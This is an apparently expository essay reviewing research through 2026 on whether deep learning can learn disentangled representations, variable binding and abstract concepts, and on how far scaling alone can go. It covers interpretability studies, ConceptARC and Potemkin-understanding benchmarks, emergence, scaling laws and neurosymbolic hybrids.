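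In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded both to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to text about it in several languages. When they strengthened this feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such a feature is abstract, and researchers can to some extent change it separately from others.

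The method also misses a lot. Claude could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Curved structures are another difficulty. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that an autoencoder can represent a curve either with a compact group of directions or with separate features that each respond to a small stretch of it. If each day of the week has its own feature, for example, someone looking at the list of features would not see that the days form a circle.

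### Whether neurons were clean all along

The original networks may never have been so tangled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

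Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that later improvements in network design make at least 99% of them easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models.

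Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron that detects V shapes in cats and cars is interpretable but represents neither cats nor cars. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related result from Goodfire. In a language model that uses only some of its parts for each input, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the error by just 2.9%. This is good evidence that the representation is sparse, but it does not show whether the representation is disentangled.

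There is also evidence that making networks easier to understand can make them perform worse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that setting more of a model's weights to zero, with its total size fixed, made it more interpretable but worse at predicting text.

### Fractured and entangled representations

A network that performs well might still be badly organised internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. "Fractured" means that a network has several separate mechanisms for what should be one, such as one way of counting bricks and another for counting apples. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism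 for each ability and keeps different abilities apart. The view opposite to their hypothesis is what they call "representational optimism", the hope that good representations develop by themselves as data and computation grow.

The factored part of this ideal resembles disentanglement, but it applies to the network's computation as well as its codes. Disentanglement does not require the unified part. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects the hypothesis to causal questions, since two representations may be equivalent on all observed data and still lead to different answers about the effects of an intervention.

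The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and produced the pixel's colour. Researchers can therefore draw each unit's output across the whole picture and see the entire representation.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and converted it into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same picture. The two networks drew practically identical skulls but represented them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained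 network, the units formed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

Changing a single weight in the evolved network sometimes opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and the picture was still a skull. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The trained network might have looked orderly along a different set of axes, as in the rotation example, so Kumar and colleagues tried other axes and also changed many weights at once in random directions. It still looked disorganised.

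### Replies to the hypothesis

The comparison favours the evolved network. People on Picbreeder had no fixed target and kept whatever looked promising, so the skull was a picture the network could already draw easily. The trained network had to copy a finished picture. An earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley suggests that this difference matters. When they used evolution to reproduce pictures already found on Picbreeder, the resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals. Kumar and colleagues accept that pursuing a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

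The network was also trained on every pixel of a single picture, so learning a general rule would have brought no benefit. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on trillions of skulls might discover symmetry, but they worry more about the frontiers of knowledge, where data are always scarce.

Two of them have since shown that gradient descent can do better. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a small helper network that tries to compress the main network's activity. The main network's loss becomes

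task loss + λ · compression error

so it has to solve the task with regular patterns that the helper can reproduce. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more orderly units. The method also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a standard technique for discouraging large weights, the transformer typically needed 98,000 training steps to solve problems it had not seen. With the best version of the helper as well, it needed 8,000.

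This is good evidence that better-organised representations can speed up generalisation. It also weakens the pessimist's case, because the remedy, an extra term in the loss, is a routine kind of change in deep learning. But Sheppard and colleagues have tried it only on small networks, and one version often prevented the transformer from generalising.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. Such failures are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the model may use the same mechanism for words and numbers and then also change the neighbouring words to keep the sentence grammatical.

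Evidence from inside the models is more mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the sum, which they count as a patchwork of tricks. But in that study, another pathway worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and combining the two results to get 95 is a sensible method. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model reused a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 when it predicted the year of a journal volume, so at least this piece of arithmetic was not fractured.

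Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones where data are scarce. If so, models should be clumsy at the frontiers of knowledge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against this prediction, although developers can generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics.

### Whether capable models are disentangled

If disentanglement requires a separate neuron for each factor, most large models probably lack it, although Cammarata's work makes this less certain. If it requires only separate directions or groups of dimensions, large models have it for many concepts. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California in a model's representations, they changed the state without disrupting the task of naming its capital.

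The claim that deep learning cannot form disentangled representations is therefore false in this weaker sense. The strict, neuron-by-neuron kind may well be missing, but models that write software and prove theorems evidently do not need it to perform well. It is still unclear whether more of it would let them learn from less data. The results on modular arithmetic and visual puzzles suggest that it might, but Montero and colleagues' result with the missing squares shows that a disentangled code alone is not enough. A decisive test would be to train two large language models on the same limited text, rewarding disentangled representations in only one of them, and compare what they learn.

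## Abstract concepts and variables

A network can represent shape and colour separately and still lack the concept "same shape", which applies to any shape. A concept is more abstract when it depends on fewer details. "Square" applies regardless of colour, size and position. "Same as" is far more abstract, since it applies to any two things that match, whether they are red squares, melodies or numbers. "Sibling" depends only on whether two people share a parent. In November 2012, Marcus wrote that deep learning techniques were "likely to face challenges in acquiring abstract ideas" and gave "sibling" and "identical to" as examples. Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) reprints the passage.

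Someone who says that a system has an abstract concept may mean any of three abilities:

- Having a category means sorting single things, for instance into squares and everything else. The system only needs to examine the thing itself.
- Applying a relation to new objects means judging pairs, including pairs of things that never occurred in training. No property of one object can settle whether it is the same as another.
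- Stating a rule over variables means expressing what holds for any objects at all, such as "if x is a sibling of y, then y is a sibling of x". Here x and y are placeholders. In Marcus's example, x = y + 2, attaching the value 5 to y is called binding, and adding 2 to it is an operation.

People can easily credit a system with concepts it does not have. Marcus describes a video about a network that learned Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The video said the network had realised that tunnelling through the wall was the best strategy. But a later, more efficient system of the same kind failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a new wall in the middle of the screen. It had learned what to do in familiar situations, which does not require any concept of a wall.

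Marcus illustrated the third ability with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately work out whether a friend has a schmister. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from a verbal definition. Current chatbots apply such definitions easily, so the dispute is now about how they do it and how reliably.

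### The binding problem

Suppose a network sees a red square and a blue circle. If it has one unit for each colour and each shape, four units become active: red, blue, square and circle. A blue square and a red circle would activate the same four. Adding up the features of the objects loses the pairing, because the order of a sum makes no difference:

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle)

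The binding problem is how to keep track of which features belong together. Ambiguity about this arises even if the code is perfectly disentangled. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe, which is different from the superposition that lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

A network could avoid the ambiguity by having a separate unit for every combination, such as "red square". But "red square" and "red circle" would then be unrelated units, so the network could not easily tell that the two objects have the same colour.

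The fullest statement of the pessimists' diagnosis is by Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They argued that the binding problem is the underlying reason why networks generalise less well than people. In an ordinary network, the design and the weights largely fix the routes that information takes, and neither changes after training. The network therefore cannot regroup information to suit a new situation. They divided the problem into three parts:

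- Segregation: dividing raw input, such as pixels, into objects.
- Representation: keeping the information about each object separate, but in a common format that allows comparison.
- Composition: relating the objects to one another and drawing conclusions from the result.

They cited as evidence image classifiers that relied on texture more than shape, and networks that had trouble learning whether two shapes were the same or different. They took such failures to mean that networks do not learn to process symbols as a by-product of training. Marcus wanted to attach a conventional symbolic program to the network, but they proposed giving networks inductive biases that favour binding, such as a set of "slots" that each hold one object and share weights.

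Greff and colleagues' position is hard to test on language models because they counted the attention mechanism of transformers among the existing methods with slots. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token of its input, so it already has part of the remedy. Text also reaches it already divided into tokens, which makes segregation much easier than in a picture, although the transformer still has to determine which tokens belong together.

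### Binding identifiers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how language models connect entities with their attributes. They told a LLaMA model, in separate sentences, that Alice lives in the capital of France and that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to connect him with Thailand rather than France.

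Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis was that the model attaches a matching label, or binding identifier, to the two members of each pair. The internal activity at each country would then be a sum of two parts:

activity at "France" = code for France + first identifier

activity at "Thailand" = code for Thailand + second identifier

Alice would carry the first identifier and Bob the second, each in the version used for people rather than the one used for countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country whose identifier matches his.

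If this is right, swapping the identifiers should make the model mix up the answers. The researchers estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 examples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added this difference at one country and subtracted it at the other, without changing the text.

| Change to the internal activity | Answers that were still correct |
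|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| Identifiers of the two countries swapped | 0–3% |
| Identifiers of the two people swapped | 0–1% |
| Both swapped | 97–99% |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because the two swaps cancelled out, as they should, which would be very unlikely if the changes had merely damaged the model. The identifiers also seem to be fairly general. In a version with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the researchers replaced the identifiers with ones from a task about coloured shapes. The model then answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% when the identifiers came from the original task.

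Every sufficiently large model in the two families that Feng and Steinhardt examined used binding identifiers, and the swaps worked better in larger models. But the tasks had only two or three pairs in simple sentences, and on one other question-answering task the model used a different mechanism. Unlike the labels in a computer program, the identifiers can be more or less similar to each other. When the researchers moved two identifiers close together, the model confused them and its accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than chance. This suggests that a long text with many similar characters could cause binding errors, though the experiment did not test such a text.

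### Variables inside a language model

Binding Bob to Thailand connects one particular thing with another. A variable has to stand for anything at all. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables with a task that psychologists have used to study rule learning in infants. The model saw two examples of a pattern and had to complete a third:

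- Pattern ABA: "cup road cup", "tree song tree", "lamp fish …" (answer: "lamp")
- Pattern ABB: "cup road road", "tree song song", "lamp fish …" (answer: "fish")

The words were random, so associations between them were no help. Llama3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, was right 95% of the time.

The researchers examined the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. At each word, a head produces a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key at each earlier word. It then copies information mainly from the words with the best match. Because the comparison measures similarity, a head can detect that two words are the same without needing a separate unit for every word. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of heads that work in sequence:

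1. Abstraction: in early layers, heads at the last word of each example find the earlier word that matches it and record its position. In effect they replace "cup" with A or B.
2. Rule application: in middle layers, heads use the sequence of As and Bs to predict which variable comes next.
3. Retrieval: in later layers, heads look up the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example.

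To test the first stage, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "cup road cup" and "road cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. The researchers copied the activity of individual heads at the final "cup" from one prompt into the other. For a small number of heads, this shifted the model's preference towards the answer that fits the other pattern, which should not happen if a head encoded only the word. They used a similar method to identify the heads of the other two stages.

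The researchers also switched heads off. Switching off the most important heads of any one kind soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to do as much damage. Those heads had shown the least effect in the copying test, so randomly chosen heads would have been a stricter comparison.

The three stages resemble what a programmer would write, but the variables are not perfectly abstract. The activity of the first two kinds of heads depended mostly on the role a word played, but also on the word itself. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model only approximates symbol processing. They suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The evidence comes from one model and two very simple patterns, so it does not show that models use the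 same mechanism when they write software or prove theorems.

### Puzzles grouped by concept

Studying a model's internal mechanisms can show that it is able to use variables in an easy task, but behavioural tests are needed to find out whether it relies on the right concept in harder ones. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) groups puzzles in the format of ARC-AGI-1 around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tests. The puzzles are easier than most in ARC-AGI-1, and each concept appears in many forms, so someone who has the concept should solve nearly all the puzzles in its group.

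Mitchell's group used this benchmark in the comparison of stated rules mentioned earlier as an example of good method. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the tests when it received the grids as numbers, while people who saw them as pictures solved 73%. But o3 gave a wrong or unintended rule for about 27% of its correct answers, while people did so for about 7% of theirs.

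In one puzzle, the solver had to delete the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but it depended on an arbitrary numbering and gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The models' rules also referred to cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and to objects and shapes less often.

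The comparison with people is imperfect. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and they had no rules for people's wrong answers. People might also have found numerical shortcuts if they had been given tables of numbers. Scores understated the models' ability on pictures, where o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29%, even with programming tools.

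Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each concept. They used only open-weight models, so the results do not cover the strongest systems. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It did well on finding the centre (83%) but badly on "same and different" (36%), and no other model scored above 44% on that concept. Marcus named "identical to" as a likely difficulty in 2012, and it is still among the hardest concepts for these models.

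Each new puzzle had ten test grids, which helps to separate inferring a rule from getting lucky. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It may still have inferred the rule in some of the other puzzles, because a model that has the rule but errs on 5% of grids will get all ten right only 60% of the time. Errors at that rate could not produce a figure as low as 23%, so the model must often have had a partial rule or applied it very unreliably. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people on the new puzzles.

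They also compared the model's internal activity across puzzles. In the layer where the effect was strongest, the activity for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, was more alike than the activity for one of them and a puzzle with a different operation in 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. For puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept, the figure was 64%. The model had evidently formed abstractions that extend across very different puzzles, but they matched the operations better than the concepts people had chosen. The researchers did not alter this activity, so they could not tell whether the model uses it to find its answers.

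### Potemkin understanding

Another test is whether a model can use a concept it defines correctly. When a student correctly explains what a haiku is, a teacher usually assumes the student can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is safe only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write incorrect haikus, so one question exposes the mistake.

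They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that says, for every possible example or definition x, whether it is valid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and S a small set of exam questions. The exam is a good test for people if every interpretation f that a person might have satisfies

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A language model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It can then pass the exam even though its interpretation, f, differs from the correct one, f*, on other questions. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors.

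"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But for concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also failed 40% of the time at each of two other tasks, producing an example under given constraints and editing one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they did not.

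Some models also gave inconsistent answers. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer in about 32% of cases when the researchers asked whether an example it had just written was an instance of the concept. The small reasoning model o3-mini did so in under 2%, so this inconsistency is not a fixed property of deep learning.

The study did not formally compare the models with people. The researchers judged that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes. This is plausible for rhymes but less obvious for psychological biases, since many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a story. All seven models are also out of date.

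*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to use its hidden rule in five other ways: write a program for it, tell correct from incorrect examples, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. These three and two Chinese models passed all five further tests on 21 to 58% of the puzzles, and on only 1 to 8% of a set of 50 new puzzles.

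These drops are less serious than they look, because a model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether varied tests reveal more failures than repeated ones, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Giving the model five different tests once each produced at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one kind of test five times did so in 20.2%. Most of these failures came from ordinary unreliability, and only about five percentage points came from the model being able to use a rule in one way but not another.

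They also report that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, since a correct program and a wrong answer can seldom agree. The models also had to work out the rule again for each test, mostly at low reasoning effort, without seeing the program they had written. Letting them see the program would be a fairer test of whether they can apply a rule they have stated. Still, a person who understood one of these simple rules would probably not need to rediscover it each time, and the results on the new puzzles leave little doubt that the models' grasp of unfamiliar rules was unreliable.

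### Whether abstraction must be built in

The claim that abstract concepts need built-in machinery combines the idea that a system needs variables and operations on them with the idea that training alone will not produce these. In his Nautilus essay, Marcus divides neural networks into "implementational" ones, whose mechanisms correspond to operations over variables, and "eliminative" ones, which lack such mechanisms. Marcus argued that only implementational networks had explained the relevant facts about human language.

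Yang and colleagues' findings support the first idea, since Llama3 solved the pattern task with something close to variables. They count against the second, because nobody designed those variables. But a pessimist could reply that the designers of transformers built in the essentials by including attention, which compares words and looks up information.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this reply by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They measured how far a network had learned an abstract rule by its flip rate. At the last word of the example, they replaced the average activity for one pattern with the average for the other, and counted how often the network then gave the answer for the other pattern. The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

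| Training data | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Roles a word can play | Always A or always B: about 0% | Either: 98% |

When its training data has little variety, a network can find a shortcut, such as learning which words usually play which role. Networks trained on a small vocabulary in which every word had a fixed role failed when the experimenters reversed the roles, while those trained on a large vocabulary still succeeded. Some networks with small vocabularies also developed abstract rules eventually, but only long after they had learned to give correct answers.

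The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that might help with symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. They also trained a plain multilayer network without attention, a kind that Greff and colleagues considered inadequate for representing several objects. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. It also reached 100% in a binding task, where the input might be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and the correct answer "tall".

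This is strong evidence that a network can learn simple variables and bindings without special machinery, but it has three limits. First, the flip rate in the pattern task shows only that a network represents the rule separately from the words, not that it has variables, although the binding task partly fills this gap. Second, the networks reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3 and applied the rule differently. Third, each word had its own place in the input, so the plain network never had to solve the segregation problem, which may be where built-in structure helps most. The models' poor results on ConceptARC pictures fit this possibility, since the models often misjudged the size of the grid.

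Pessimists can also object that approximate variables are not good enough, because a rule that holds for any x should never depend on what x is. Computer programs should meet that standard, but people do not, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. The practical concern is how often the approximation fails, which seems to be rarely in simple patterns but often in puzzles with unfamiliar rules.

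The pessimists' best remaining argument is that networks need far more data than infants do. Marcus and colleagues found in 1999 that seven-month-olds could pick up rules of this kind in two minutes, while most of Li and Webb's networks trained on two to five million examples. Llama3 needed just two examples, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. Mondorf and colleagues also found that a small network trained only on their puzzles did much better with more examples. It solved 18% of the test grids with three examples of each puzzle and 77% with 24, which was more than any of the large models solved with only three.

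## Whether deep learning can acquire these skills without new ideas

The small network in Mondorf and colleagues' study got better at the puzzles because it had more examples, with no change to its design. Optimists expect most of deep learning's remaining gaps to close in much the same way. Their argument has three premises:

1. General methods that can use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge of a task.
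2. As networks grew, they acquired skills that nobody had designed.
3. The skills still missing are of the same kind as those that networks have already acquired.

If all three are true, scaling and ordinary engineering should supply the missing skills too.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on 70 years of AI research to make the best-known case for general methods. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors of edges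 and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. With a fixed amount of computation, a researcher can improve a program only by adding knowledge, which helps at first. But much more computation becomes available within a few years, and the added knowledge tends to make the program worse at using it. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

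The bitter lesson is about which kind of method tends to work best, so one can accept it and still believe that language models lack something important. Sutton himself does not think today's methods are enough. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

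### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion weights. Such jumps encouraged optimists, because the next larger model might have a skill that earlier ones showed no sign of.

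Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten digits, that the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, and that its error rate per digit halves whenever its scale grows tenfold:

| Relative scale | Each digit right | All ten digits right |
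|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | about 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 59.9% |

The last column is the middle one raised to the tenth power. Someone who tested only the two smallest models and gave credit only for perfect answers would see no progress, even though the error rate had halved. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly under a score that gave partial credit. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

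This does not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their pre-training error fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured with smoother scores. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a newer ability of this kind. The largest model in one family, with 27 billion weights, improved itself by editing those weights directly, which the smaller models could not do.

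Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero, which gives optimists some support. But if skills usually improve smoothly, a fine-grained score that stays flat as models grow is evidence that scale may not help. That evidence can be misleading, since small transformers did not get better at forming English questions when trained on ten times as much text, yet GPT-2 did fairly well after training on far more.

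### How much past success proves

*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from about 2022, accepts that deep learning researchers had often proved sceptics wrong, but argues against inferring future success from that record. Sutton's examples all came from areas such as chess and object recognition, where everyone agrees what a right answer is. In a study of data scientists working on car financing, by contrast, the team had great trouble deciding what their system should predict, and more computation does not help with that decision.

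Part of this objection is weaker now. Language models draft contracts, summarise meetings and write software from vague requests, so general methods have succeeded well outside Sutton's original examples. But many of the most impressive gains since then, in mathematics, programming and games, again came where success is easy to check. The premise that the missing skills resemble the acquired ones is weakest for work where success is hard to check.

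Cremer's pessimists also doubted that trial and error could reach a goal as ill-defined as intelligence without a better theory of deep learning. Trial and error has worked well so far. Patel (2026) observes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that deep learning's progress over the past decade and a half did not need much new theory. In a study that Patel (2026) describes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, better training data explained more of the improvement in pre-training between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through ordinary engineering, as researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially.

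Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that trial and error needs a measure of success, and that turning a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot game takes most of the effort. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as a system's error on unseen text or the time it takes to master an unfamiliar video game. A better learning method would probably score well on these measures, but they would not show whether a system gives sound advice on running a hospital, so Wu's objection still holds for skills they do not capture.

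### Possible in principle and affordable in practice

The optimists' claim that deep learning can acquire these skills without new ideas is almost trivially true if computation is unlimited, because a large enough network could store a good reply to every possible message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible messages of 1,000 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The claim is interesting only if deep learning can acquire the skills with a feasible amount of data and computation.

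Pessimists have a good argument here against scaling alone. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error fell roughly as

error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. If developers doubled the computation in their largest training runs every year, halving the error would take 20 years. Part of the error can never disappear, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

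The same argument is much weaker against deep learning as a whole, because developers can change how they train models. Reasoning models were trained differently, and this improved their mathematics more than one would expect from a small drop in average prediction error. That kind of training is also limited, by the supply of problems whose answers can be checked.

### What counts as deep learning

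If reinforcement learning on chains of thought lies outside deep learning, the pessimists were right that something else was needed. Cremer's definition, training multi-layered networks end to end with differentiable steps, gives different answers for different parts of a modern system:

| System | What happens | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | The error in each predicted word adjusts every layer | Yes |
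| Chain of thought | The same network reads its own words and continues | The network is; the written steps are not differentiable |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A program marks the answer, and the mark adjusts every layer | Yes, on a slightly broad reading |
| Code interpreter | A hand-written program runs the code that the network writes | The network is; the whole system is not |
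| Proof checker | A hand-written program accepts or rejects each proof | Depends on when developers use it |

Training cannot trace an error in the final answer back through a written chain of thought in the usual way, because the model has to choose one word at each step. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the chosen word as it was or replaces it with another, so the choice gives training no useful gradient.

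Reinforcement learning gets round this by adjusting the probability of the whole attempt. In its simplest form, for each attempt,

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × slope of ln P(attempt)

Suppose the model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so a correct attempt gets a factor of +0.75, which makes it more likely, and a wrong one gets −0.25, which makes it less likely. The checking program doesn't have to have a slope, because the formula uses only the network's slope. This is still gradient-based training of a many-layered network, and researchers were using it well before Cremer's interviews. It seems fairer to call it a new use of deep learning than a departure from it.

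A proof checker can have three roles. During training, it is just another source of rewards. If the model consults it while searching for a proof, it is a tool like the code interpreter. If people run it only on the finished proof, it shows that the proof is valid but adds nothing to the model's skill.

The definition also excludes some things that most people would call deep learning. For example, it excludes the improvement in the model that edited its own weights, because the edits were made without gradients, even though the system was a neural network before and after.

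### Hybrids of networks and symbols

Marcus claimed in July 2025 that models' use of tools had settled the argument in the pessimists' favour. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* points to models that write and run Python programs while they work, and that do better on hard tests with such tools than without them. Neurosymbolic systems, which Marcus had recommended for decades, combine networks with explicit operations on symbols. Python provides the operations over variables that Marcus had long said networks lacked.

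The usual reply is that the network learned to use the tools. Nobody wrote rules for when to call the interpreter, what program to write or what to do with the result. Python had also been available for decades, but it was not enough by itself to solve these problems. On this view, the network is like an accountant who uses a spreadsheet but is still the one who understands the accounts.

Marcus correctly forecast that the most useful systems would combine neural networks with conventional programs. To test whether the network itself lacks a skill, one can take those tools away. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, solving five of six problems and writing its proofs in ordinary prose. A network without tools would do worse at long multiplication, but people also need paper for that. Tools make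 reasoning faster and more accurate, but networks can largely do it without them.

### The list of 2020, six years on

Cremer and Whittlestone defined each ability on their list in one sentence, so readers can check whether the experts' complaints still hold. The table covers eleven abilities related to generalisation, language, reasoning, representation and memory.

| Ability | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
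|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Large models almost always write grammatical sentences | Overcome |
| Mathematical reasoning | AI systems have proved famous conjectures | Overcome |
| Hierarchical decomposition: dividing a task into smaller parts | Reasoning models routinely work through problems in stages | Overcome |
| Active learning: exploring in self-directed ways | Leading models discover the rules of unfamiliar games, but these are small, closed worlds | Partly overcome |
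| Cross-domain generalisation | One model handles many subjects, but does best where answers are checkable | Partly overcome |
| Causal reasoning | Networks can learn to experiment; slow and costly experiments are a harder case | Partly overcome |
| Variable binding | Networks learn approximate variables, which are less reliable in unfamiliar puzzles | Partly overcome |
| Disentanglement | Many concepts have their own directions, but separate codes do not guarantee recombination | Partly overcome |
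| Efficient learning from little data | A few examples often suffice during a task, but training takes far more data than people need | Partly overcome |
| Reinterpretation: revising old conclusions without retraining | Models can correct themselves, but often cling to early mistakes | Partly overcome |
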